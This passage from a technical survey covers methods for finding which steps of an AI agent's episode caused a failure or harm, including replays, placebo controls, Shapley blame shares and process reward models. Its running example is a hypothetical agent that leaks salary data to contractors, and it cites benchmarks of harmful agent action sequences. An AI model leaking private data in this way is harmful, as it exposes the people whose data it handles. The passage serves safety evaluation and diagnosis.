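6. Do the same with the original action left in place, and compare the two counts.

Placebo replays, which repeat the original action, show how often the agent avoids the harm on a second try even when nothing is changed. Anthropic re-ran its security-test incidents from chosen points, but most published studies re-run failed tasks and count how often the agent succeeds.

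### Letting the same agent decide again

Causal Agent Replay, the tool that Shah built to find the point of commitment, offers five ways to change an episode:

| Change | Example in the salary leak |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent chooses a mailing list again |
| Force an action | The researcher makes it choose the list of finance staff |
| Replace what a tool returned | The directory now shows that the list includes contractors |
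| Edit the earlier history | The employee's request now says "finance staff only" |
| Switch to another model | A different model takes over from step 4 |

Redrawing is the simplest change because the researcher doesn't need to know what the right action was. They give the agent exactly what it saw the first time and let it choose again. If harm becomes much rarer, the outcome depended on choices that this agent could easily have made differently.

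Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which can make the comparison between steps misleading. In step 1 of the salary leak, the agent only finds the workbook. But redrawing that step also gives the agent a new chance at steps 3 and 4, so the risk falls from 1 back to its starting value of 0.3. Redrawing step 4 lowers the risk only to 0.5, so finding the workbook seems to matter more than choosing the list.

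The table gives the risk of a leak after each kind of change. A correct action at step 5 would be to hold the email back.

| Step | Redraw the step | Repeat the original action | Substitute a correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the workbook | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2. Read it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3. Export it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4. Pick the list | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Send the email | 1 | 1 | 0 |
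| 6. Report success | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To avoid the trap, Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect that chance can't explain. This is step 4 in the table.

Placebo replays, which repeat the original action at a step instead of redrawing it, are another solution. At step 1, the risk is 0.3 either way, so redrawing that step did not itself change the risk. The two risks differ by 0.2 at step 3 and by 0.5 at step 4. This comparison also detects the export, the decisive step, which the commitment rule misses.

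Shah tested the rule on small artificial processes with a known cause, such as one with three steps in which the middle step decides the outcome. The tool found that step. These tests show that the calculation works, but they don't show how well the rule performs on real agents, whose episodes are longer and have unknown causes. The tool also has an estimator for dividing blame among steps that act together.

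### Substituting a better action

To find the decisive step, a researcher has to replace an action with a correct one. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for failures by teams of agents. (This is not the team behind Who&When.) A language model reads the failed episode and the task's correct answer, then writes a small correction for the first step. The system inserts the correction and re-runs the rest of the episode. If the task still fails, the system moves on to the next step, and it labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive one.

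The published algorithm runs each correction only once, so it can blame the wrong step when the agent's behavior varies between runs. In the salary leak, the language model would make no important correction at step 1, but a rollout from there still avoids the leak 70% of the time. When that happens, the search would stop and blame step 1. With the same 70% chance at step 2, the probability that the search stops at one of these two steps is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. The problem is smaller for failures that recur on almost every try.

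In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) write three corrections for each step and hold the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Using three makes it less likely that one poor correction hides a faulty step, but more likely that a success occurs by chance. At step 1 of the salary leak, at least one of three rollouts would avoid the leak 97% of the time even if the corrections did nothing. *VERSE* (2026), which re-runs recorded coding tasks, counts a repair only if it also works in a second replay. This test is stricter, but a change to step 1 that did nothing would still pass it 49% of the time.

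CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures in mathematics, programming and web search. For the 181 repairs on the two web-search benchmarks, it used a language model to predict whether the changed episode would have succeeded, rather than re-running it. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each benchmark by hand and found that 90.9% and 86.2% were valid.

Another difficulty is that both systems give the correcting model the right answer, although they instruct it not to reveal that answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, results fell by 21 percentage points on one web-search benchmark and 6 on the other.

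A correction can succeed by using information that a reasonable agent wouldn't have had, so its success doesn't show that the agent was careless. For example, a model that knew the list included contractors would replace the list and prevent the leak, even if the list's name gave no sign of outsiders.

Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) limit this advantage in *ToolAnchor*. Their language model reads the whole failed episode to choose a step, but writes the replacement using only what the agent knew before that step. They tested this on 100 failed text searches and 100 failed visual searches. When the agent resumed from its original context, it succeeded in 4% of the text searches and 11% of the visual ones. With the better of two correcting models, these figures rose to 9% and 23%. The difference for text searches could be due to chance.

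Testing every step takes many re-runs, so *DoVer* (2025) starts with a hypothesis about the fault, based on the log. It edits a message or plan at the suspected step, then resumes the system from a saved checkpoint. For the salary leak, the hypothesis might be that the agent chose the wrong list at step 4, so only that step would need testing. The test can reject a wrong hypothesis but won't reveal a fault that nobody suspected.

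### Measuring repairs against a placebo

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used placebo replays to score how well language models diagnose failures. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The failures are business errors, such as a refund of the wrong amount, not safety incidents. A program checks the final state of the shop's records exactly.

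The test used 62 failed episodes, which averaged 66 steps. Thirteen models read each episode, and each model named one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and ran five rollouts. They then ran five placebo replays from the same step and subtracted the placebo success rate from the success rate with the replacement. They also deleted or shortened free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model couldn't pass instructions to the agent.

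The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The weakest raised it by 32.3 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. The same five failures remained with every model.

When Canale and Soulis ran the placebo, choosing a step at random and repeating the original action, the agent went on to complete the task 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a useless diagnosis could have looked helpful. The agent probably succeeded this often because many randomly chosen steps come before the mistake, which lets it make the crucial decision again. Replays from the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, had succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but Canale and Soulis had deliberately selected failures for which this rate was low.

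In one episode, the results depended heavily on the chosen step. The agent handled a complaint about late deliveries in 44 steps, but its email to the customer at step 43 was inadequate. Most models replaced the email, and usually all five rollouts succeeded, compared with one of five placebo replays. Another model changed the refund at step 42 instead. None of its rollouts succeeded, but three of the five placebo replays from step 42 did, probably because the agent wrote a new email in each one.

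Correcting the end of the episode is unreliable. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. When models chose the last step freely, 90% of rollouts succeeded, but they tended to choose it when the only fault was a missing action at the end.

A model can score high without finding the decisive step. In the salary leak, correcting the export would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0 and score 50 points, while correcting the list would lower it from 1 to 0 and score 100. The later correction scores higher because the placebo replay at step 3 gives the agent another chance to choose a safe list. Canale and Soulis accept this. They think an operator mainly needs a correction that works, and that both an early and a late one can be right.

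The results also apply only to failures that recur. To enter the benchmark, a task had to go wrong in at least two of three fresh attempts. An accident that an agent causes once in 20 tries would rarely meet this requirement, and many safety incidents may be similarly rare.

### Planting a fault in a good episode

Researchers can also turn a successful episode into a failed one. *Who&When Pro* replayed the opening of a successful episode exactly, introduced one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept the result only if the task now failed. This produced 12,326 failed episodes from 26 benchmarks, and none needed an annotator to locate the fault. AgenTracer also adds planted faults to its training data.

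If a researcher planted the contractor list in a safe salary episode and the salaries then leaked, that choice would clearly have been enough to cause the leak. But the test wouldn't show which step caused a leak that happened naturally. It also needs a placebo, such as a harmless typing error planted at step 1. The agent would still leak the salaries in 30% of rollouts, so a filter that kept every unsafe result would sometimes label the typing error as the cause.

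Planted faults can also be too easy to recognize. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that examines the words in each step without comparing steps. Two of the text-based systems in *Who&When Pro* record the agent's reasoning. Using only that reasoning, the classifier found the planted fault in 100% of one system's episodes and 95.2% of the other's.

For ALFAgent, which plays text games, the fault could be found without reading the text, because the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 episodes. This was a side effect of how the makers resumed the agent. GPT-4.1, given the whole transcript, found only 58.8% of the faults. Small models trained on the ALFAgent labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

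Xu and Gao found a similar pattern in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A word-based classifier given only the current step located 65.7% of the planted faults and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted faults and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the classifier's gap may come from differences between the tasks, since all the coding failures in the set were planted. Still, a good score on planted faults is weak evidence that a method can find natural ones.

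### Restoring the same state

All of these tests assume that the restored episode starts in the state the original was in at the chosen step. That state obviously includes the agent's context, the files and the databases. It also includes the data programs hold in memory, the clock time and the random numbers they draw, which a saved copy can easily leave out.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how often a restored copy of an environment behaves differently from the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random. Each restored copy had the same hash, a short code computed from the data, as the saved state. They then let the original and the copy continue under the same rules. The copy behaved differently from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the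 time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved data didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each restored copy started the sequence from the beginning, although the original run had already used part of it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, all 24 copies matched the original run.

Comparing restored copies with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem, because five copies of each state always agreed. This agreement could also make a set of rollouts look more reliable than it is, because 20 rollouts that all meet the same tool failures at the same points are not 20 independent tests.

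In the experiment, a fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model. It retried failed tools until they worked, so the final result never changed. Nobody has yet measured how often such differences would change what a real agent does.

They matter more for reproducing a particular run than for estimating an average risk, because rollouts used to estimate an average need realistic random events but not the same ones. Researchers should still check that a restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that DoVer, *Who&When Pro* and Causal Agent Replay do not report measuring how closely the two match.

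A safer way to restore a state is to start from the beginning and repeat every recorded action. Canale and Soulis did this in their simulated shop and checked that each tool returned exactly the same data as in the original run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* applied the method to coding agents, comparing the output and the changed files after each command but ignoring expected differences such as timestamps. Even so, only 70 of 94 runs (74%) were reproducible. The study dropped the others because they printed values that change from run to run, so its results cover the more predictable episodes.

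Those agents worked without a network connection. An agent that uses live websites and email would be much harder to restore. Some agent systems also have no way to save and resume a run, and DoVer reports that adding one took considerable engineering work. Providers also update the models they host, so an investigator who waits too long may test a different agent.

### How many rollouts a label needs

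Shah reports results with Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion. If all n rollouts succeed, the lower bound of the 95% interval is n/(n + 3.84). Five successes out of five give a lower bound of 5/8.84, or about 57%, so a correction that worked every time in ReplayRCA might really work only six times in ten. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise the bound to 84%. Each model's average score is more reliable because it combines 62 failures.

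Detecting smaller effects takes far more rollouts. Redrawing step 3 of the salary leak gives a risk of 0.3, and repeating the original action gives 0.5. A researcher would need about 93 rollouts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If harm follows in 1% of rollouts, there is an 82% chance that a set of 20 will include no harmful ones.

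The step that Shah's rule picks as the point of commitment can depend on the number of rollouts. Suppose the office agent would hold back the email in 5% of the redraws of step 5. Twenty rollouts would contain about one such case, too few to rule out chance, so the rule would pick step 4. With 200 rollouts there would be about ten cases, and the rule would pick step 5. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore decide in advance how large an effect must be to count.

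Testing all 50 steps of an episode with 20 rollouts each takes 1,000 rollouts. Rollouts that start at later steps are shorter, so the total work equals about 510 complete episodes. The placebo replays need no extra rollouts, because a redraw of step 4 keeps the original step 3 and so serves as a placebo replay for step 3.

Repeatedly halving the search range takes far fewer rollouts than testing every step. The researcher measures the risk in the middle of the episode, then repeats the process on the first half if the risk is already high and on the second half if it isn't. An episode of fifty steps takes about six rounds of 20 rollouts, or 120 in total.

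This search works only if the risk never falls during the episode. Suppose an agent exports a salary sheet at step 20, deletes it at step 30 and exports it again at step 45, just before sending it. If the agent rarely deletes such files, the risk at step 25 will be high. The search will move to the first half and settle on step 20, although the agent later undid that mistake.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* combines the two approaches to measure how an agent's chance of success changes during a failed coding run. It starts with eight rollouts at every fifth step, and at every tenth after step 50. Where the chance of success drops sharply, it halves the interval to locate the drop more precisely. It then raises the number of rollouts to 32 on each side of the largest drop. The 47 runs needed an average of 331 rollouts each, about 55 of which were used to test labels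 from language models.

Even this effort often failed to identify one step. In simulated repetitions, the procedure located the largest drop exactly 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. One reason is that many failures have no clear turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. In two runs, the chance clearly rose again before the end.

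The study had more success finding a step after which the agent's chance of completing the task stayed below 15%, and it found one in all 47 runs. The paper calls this step a point of no return, although a different agent or a person might still have completed the task. If 24 rollouts from a step all fail, for example, the agent's true chance from there is unlikely to exceed about 10%.

Limits on the length of a rollout can distort the results too. The coding agents had 100 steps in total, so a rollout from step 60 had only 40 left. Overall, 31% of rollouts ran out of steps. When the researchers gave ten of the runs the full 100 steps again, the location of the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them. In a safety test, a short limit can hide harm, because an agent that runs out of steps before it sends the email counts as safe. Anthropic's five-turn re-runs have this weakness.

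### Actions too harmful to repeat

A rollout carries out the agent's actions again. Redrawing step 5 of the salary leak 20 times would send the salaries to the contractors 20 more times. Researchers therefore replace dangerous tools with mocks, which return a reply without carrying out the action. Shah uses only mocked tools and does not cover real tools with lasting effects.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a test system for agents, routes every tool call through a layer that records the call and can change the tool's reply before the agent sees it. A similar layer could report an email as sent without sending it.

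The simplest mock returns the reply recorded in the original episode, but this works only while the agent repeats what it did before. If the agent chooses a different mailing list, the recording contains no matching reply. The reply then has to come from a simulation of the mail system or from a language model, and the measured risk will depend partly on how realistic that reply is.

A replay is especially likely to miss how a person would have reacted to the changed step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied this kind of replay in conversations without tools. They replaced one of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and then repeated the user's recorded messages. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one such replacement improved the result. But a real user might have responded differently to that reply, and Li and colleagues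 say their estimates exclude such reactions.

In the salary case, suppose the agent sends only the summary to the longer list. Someone in finance might reply asking for the full workbook, and the agent might then send it to everyone on the list. A rollout with recorded messages would never include that request, so the first email would look safe.

Mocking also limits what the outcome check can examine. If the mail system is mocked, the check can't search a contractor's mailbox for salaries and has to rely on the attempted call. This could overstate the harm if the company's mail filter would have blocked the attachment, or understate it if a staff member's account forwards messages to an outside address.

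The agent may also realize that a tool is fake and behave differently. Placebo replays with the same mock cancel out errors that affect both sets of rollouts equally. They don't help when the mock is wrong only about the new action being tested.

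## Dividing blame among steps that act together

Correcting one step and re-running the episode can identify a cause only if correcting a single step is enough to make the episode safe. Suppose the office agent had emailed the salary workbook to two mailing lists that both included outside contractors. Neither email would be a decisive step, because if one were corrected, the salaries would still have leaked through the other.

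Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists worked on how to divide blame among joint causes long before AI agents existed. Some of their methods are used to determine which steps count as causes, and others to assign each step a share of the harm.

### When neither step was necessary

The standard test in law is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the original leak, where the agent sent one email, the export, the choice of list and the sending all pass this test. In the version with two emails, neither email passes, because the leak would still have happened through the other.

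Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible account of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified it. In the simplified version, a set of events X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if X had been different and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were.
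3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

Keeping other facts fixed lets us identify a step as a cause even when a backup would have led to the same harm. Suppose a scheduled job would have emailed the same workbook to the contractors an hour later if the agent had not. The agent's email then fails the but-for test, because the salaries would have leaked anyway. But the job never sent anything. If we keep that fact fixed, removing the agent's email prevents the leak, so the email was a cause.

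The two versions of the definition treat the two emails differently. The original also allows changes to other facts, within limits, so each email is a cause because it would have been decisive if the other had not gone out. In the simplified version, the other email has to stay, so only the pair is a cause and each email is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks calling each email a cause sounds more natural, but that the simplified version has the advantage of distinguishing a harm that either event could produce from one that needed both. He knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is correct and judges them by their usefulness.

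*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, extends the original definition by giving each event a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote has a degree of 1.

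Each of the two emails gets a degree of 1/2, because removing one would prevent the leak only if the other were also removed. The export still gets 1, since exporting only the summary would have kept the salaries out of both emails. With three outside lists, each email would get 1/3, and correcting any two would not stop the leak. A developer can therefore take a low degree as a warning that fixing that step alone will not help.

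The degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. In the original leak, steps 3, 4 and 5 each get a degree of 1, so the measure does not rank them. Finding and reading the workbook would also get 1 if the investigator counts failing to find it as an alternative.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the office agent had exported the workbook and thought there was a 10% chance that the "Finance team" list included outsiders, its blame for choosing that list would be 0.1.

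An investigator could also base the blame on what the agent should have known. If the list's membership page was one click away, the blame could be close to 1. Neither number is a moral judgment, because the definitions ignore intentions and the other options available. But *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

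### Dividing the risk

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the members of a team. Here the members are steps and the total is the rise in risk. An investigator fixes some steps at their original actions, lets the agent decide the others again, and measures how often harm follows. For the original salary leak, the results are:

| Steps fixed at their original actions | Risk of a leak |
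|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | 0.3 |
| Step 3 (whole workbook) | 0.5 |
| Step 4 (list with contractors) | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 |

How much a step adds depends on whether the other is already fixed. The Shapley value averages over both orders:

| Order | Step 3 adds | Step 4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, then step 4 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Step 4, then step 3 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
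| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.3 to 1. The other steps get nothing, because this agent always takes them. For n steps, the share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of steps that leaves out i, |S| is the number of steps in it, and v(S) is the risk with those steps fixed.

Simpler calculations get the total wrong. Freeing one step at a time in the full episode gives 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9, while fixing one step at a time in a fresh episode gives 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. Together, the two steps add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value gives each step half of that extra.

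Another option is to give the extra amount to the later step. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced a version that averages only over orders consistent with known causes. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains that this version gives the extra amount to whichever member comes last. Using time order in place of causal order gives 0.2 to step 3 and 0.5 to step 4, the same sizes as the advantages in reinforcement learning. However, the agent's choice of list does not depend on the export, so a purely causal version would not restrict the order and would give 0.3 and 0.4.

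Using time order also requires far fewer measurements, each of which takes a batch of rollouts. It needs only the risk at the start and after each step, or 51 measurements for a 50-step episode. The ordinary Shapley value needs one for every set of steps, which is 64 for six steps and more than a million for twenty. It also requires keeping later actions the same after earlier ones have changed, which may make no sense. For example, an agent that exported only the summary cannot attach a workbook it never created.

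Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, reduces the computation by sampling orders of the steps at random and pairing each with its reverse. Shah tested it on an artificial process that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The tool gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, and an irrelevant third step about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91. The test did not show how many rollouts a real agent's episode would need.

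### What the shares are compared with

The Shapley value depends on what happens at the steps that are not fixed. In the calculation above, the same agent chooses those steps again, so the shares reflect how this episode differed from the agent's usual behavior. If the agent always exported the whole workbook, step 3 would get no blame and step 4 would get 0.5. If it also always chose the list with contractors, every share would be 0, even though the agent would leak the salaries every time.

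An investigator can avoid excusing bad habits by putting in correct actions instead. The leak then happens only if steps 3, 4 and 5 all keep their original actions, so each gets a third. Skipping the steps altogether gives yet another answer, because the leak also required the agent to find and read the workbook:

| What replaces a step that is not fixed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
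|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh decision by the same agent | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A correct action | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last row shows that a step can get a large value merely because it was necessary. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns about this in a related setting. It calculates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's written instructions by deleting steps and measuring how often the agent still succeeds. When each step depends on the one before it, removing one from the middle can make the whole procedure fail, so that step gets a large value whether or not its content was especially useful.

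The values were still informative in their experiments on three sets of instructions with 9 to 11 steps. Deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values first reduced success faster than deleting steps in the order ranked by simpler methods. Testing one deletion at a time produced many ties. Computing exact values required testing 512 to 2,048 versions of the instructions, each on three tasks. The researchers could reuse these fixed instructions, but every new incident would need its own calculation.

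The shares also depend on how the episode is scored. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley shares for successful episodes and a search for the first error in failed ones, but they have not tested the scheme. They score a failed episode as 0, so its shares would have to sum to 0. Scoring harm as 1, as in the salary example, leaves a nonzero total to divide among the steps.

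Even accurate shares of blame do not show which combinations of corrections would prevent the harm. If a harm involves two steps, the Shapley value with correct replacements gives each step 1/2, whether the harm needed both steps or either one was enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for every set of corrections that makes a failed episode succeed and contains no unnecessary corrections. In the leak with two emails, one set would be correcting the export, and the other would be blocking both emails.

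The method replaces chosen messages or actions with clean versions and re-runs the rest several times. It accepts a set of replacements if enough of the runs succeed and no smaller part of the set would also make enough runs succeed. The resulting set is more useful to a developer than a list of fractions, but finding it requires a clean version of each faulty step. Researchers already have one if they planted the fault, but somebody has to write it after a real incident.

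### Fairness rules that conflict

The choice between these methods depends partly on what counts as a fair division. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares methods for dividing blame among agents that work together. The total to divide is the gap between the agents' result and the best possible one. The table lists six of the properties the paper considers. The "One at a time" method blames each agent for the improvement it could have made by itself.

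| Property | Shapley value | One at a time | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the gap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the gap | Yes | No | No |
| Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made | No | No | No |
| Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance: an agent that contributes nothing to the gap gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
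| Performance monotonicity: an agent that does as well or better, while the others stay the same, does not get more blame | No | Yes | Only a weaker form |

There is a proof that no method of dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity all at once. A small example shows why. One agent exports the whole workbook. Another can either email it to a list that includes contractors or hold the email back. The result scores 1 if the finance team gets its summary without a leak, and 0 otherwise.

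- If the mailing agent sends the email, the exporting agent could have fixed the result alone by exporting only the summary. Nothing the mailing agent could do would help. Invariance gives the mailing agent no blame, and efficiency gives all of it to the exporting agent.
- If the mailing agent holds the email back, neither agent could have fixed the result alone, because both would have to change. Symmetry and efficiency give each of them half.

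The score is 0 in both cases, so under performance monotonicity the mailing agent's blame cannot rise when it holds the email back. But the other three properties imply that the blame rises from 0 to 1/2.

A better score doesn't solve the problem for the Shapley value. If preventing the leak without delivering the summary scores 0.4, the mailing agent gets 0.2 of the blame when it leaks the salaries and 0.3 when it prevents the leak. The exporting agent's blame falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Using these numbers to reward the mailing agent would discourage it from stopping leaks.

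Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this kind of effect in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves for a penalty. The overriding agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it acted on accurate beliefs about its partner.

Blaming agents one at a time avoids that problem but has the same weakness as the but-for test. In another simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice. The method assigned too much blame in total when one correct choice would have been enough to change the outcome, and no blame when two were needed.

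The paper's compromise, average participation, takes the improvement each possible group of agents could have made, divides it equally among the members who matter, and averages the results over all the groups. It never assigns too much blame in total, but it often assigns too little.

### Actions that respond to earlier ones

Actual causation also needs adjustment when later decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose the office agent sends the salary email, checks its "sent" folder, sees the message there and does nothing more. If the message had been missing, the agent would have sent it then. Preventing the leak therefore takes two changes, so the but-for test gives a strange joint cause, which is sending the email and then not sending it again.

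In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) use a similar example, about an assassin who poisons a drink unless it already contains poison. They argue that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the changed version of events as it actually had. The office agent did nothing because it saw the sent message. In the changed version it would not have seen one, so its inaction becomes a background condition and only sending the message is a cause.

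Halpern's definition handles that case but has trouble with opponents who adapt. In another of their examples, adapted here to an office, a security agent can block either email or a shared folder, and a malicious agent sees its choice and uses the other route. The security agent blocks email, so the malicious agent leaks the salaries through the folder. If we hold the malicious agent's use of the folder fixed, blocking the folder would have prevented the leak, so the definition counts the security agent's choice as a cause. But the malicious agent would have switched to email, so the security agent had no control over the outcome.

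The 2022 definition starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. It then divides those actions into causes and background conditions according to whether each agent's information would have changed. Stopping the malicious agent would have been enough to prevent the outcome, so the set doesn't include the security agent's choice.

The degree of responsibility also needs a correction, because the usual formula assigns less responsibility to a more persistent agent. An office agent that would have tried again gets only 1/2 for its email, because preventing the leak takes two changes, while an agent that would have given up after one attempt gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own background conditions in its favor. They also account for how many different causes the agent took part in.

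In tests with one version of the card game Goofspiel, agents took 12 actions per game, and most games had at least 13 actual causes under Halpern's definition. In most games, at least two actions broke the rule about information. Correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% with one method of assigning responsibility and up to 112% with another.

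A language model's choices are partly random, so rollouts show how often an agent would have sent the email again, but not whether it would have done so on that occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same probabilities and still give different answers about a particular episode, so the choice of model can change which steps count as causes. The Shapley calculation for the salary leak doesn't require this choice, because it uses only the risks.

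### Harm assembled from harmless steps

Steps can also combine to cause harm when each one looks acceptable. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measured how often harm came from a sequence of individually plausible actions. The rate ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across models and averaged 21.0%. By type of task, it was highest for unauthorized access, at 32.9%, and was 28.1% for information leaks.

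*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, AAAI symposium series) found that 10 of 14 plans broke company policy even though every subtask passed safety checks on its own.

*SEAM* (2026) builds such cases for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Neither the user's instruction nor any single screen reveals the harm, so the agent has to combine a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them, all from different pages. Each task also has a safe version in which one fact about the object differs, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. The final confirmation is the risky step, but someone who marked only that step would miss the agent's failure to connect the facts.

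When steps cause a problem together, there can be several good ways to repair it. *Dittany* (2026) gives the example of a trip whose hotel and transport are each acceptable on their own but together exceed the budget. Changing either could solve the problem, and the better choice may depend on which results the rest of the plan can still use.

*Multi-Pivot Attribution* tests a repair method that may choose several steps. It uses 180 simulated episodes, 70 of which leak private information. A language model reads each episode and scores every step from 0 to 1 for its part in a leak. The method then selects steps from the highest score down until the remaining scores add up to no more than 0.25. The next table shows how often each approach selected every step labelled as a violation, and how much of the episodes' text it marked for cleaning.

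| Steps selected | All violating steps covered | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring step only | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Several, highest scores first | 83.3% | 55.5% |
| Several, in random order | 95.2% | 65.8% |
| Every step | 100% | 100% |

The 1.4% is one leak in 70. The measure almost guarantees a figure this low, since one step can't cover several labels, so the figure isn't strong evidence against blaming a single step. Correcting one step might still have stopped the leak. In the salary case, an annotator might label the reading, the export and the email as violations, although blocking the email would have been enough. Covering every violating step is a better goal for cleaning up afterwards, when private data may remain in several places in the agent's context.

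Other choices limit what the results show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the labels, and people checked only 25 episodes, though they agreed almost perfectly with it. The researchers set the score of each selected step to zero, as if the cleaning had worked perfectly, and did not re-run the episodes. With a weaker model as the scorer, coverage for the highest-scores-first method fell from 83.3% to 40.0%.

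Adding up the scores also assumes that each step contributes a fixed amount of risk. In the salary leak, removing the salary figures from the export would make the choice of list harmless, but an additive method would still give that choice its original score. The method could then keep selecting steps after the risk was gone.

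## Training a model to score every step

An investigator who re-runs an episode, or divides the blame among its steps, has to start again with every new incident. A process reward model is trained in advance on a large collection of labelled steps. It can then score each step of a new episode without any rollouts, even while the agent is still working. The meaning of its scores depends on where the labels came from.

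### Origins in mathematics

Researchers first built process reward models, which score each step, to check solutions to mathematics problems. An outcome reward model judges a solution only by its final answer. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of solutions as right or wrong to create the PRM800K dataset. According to *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), this work was the first to show that a model trained on steps is better at picking the best of several solutions than one trained on final answers.

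Labelling by hand was expensive. In Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with rollouts. From each step of a solution, a language model writes several fresh completions, and a program compares their answers with the known correct one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual ways to turn K completions into a label y for step t:

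- **Soft label:** yₜ = (number of completions that reach the correct answer) / K
- **Hard label:** yₜ = 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Math-Shepherd's hard rule therefore marks a step as bad only if every completion from it fails.

To train the scorer, researchers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a small classifier. After each step, the classifier gives a score rₜ between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution up to that point. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

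L = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

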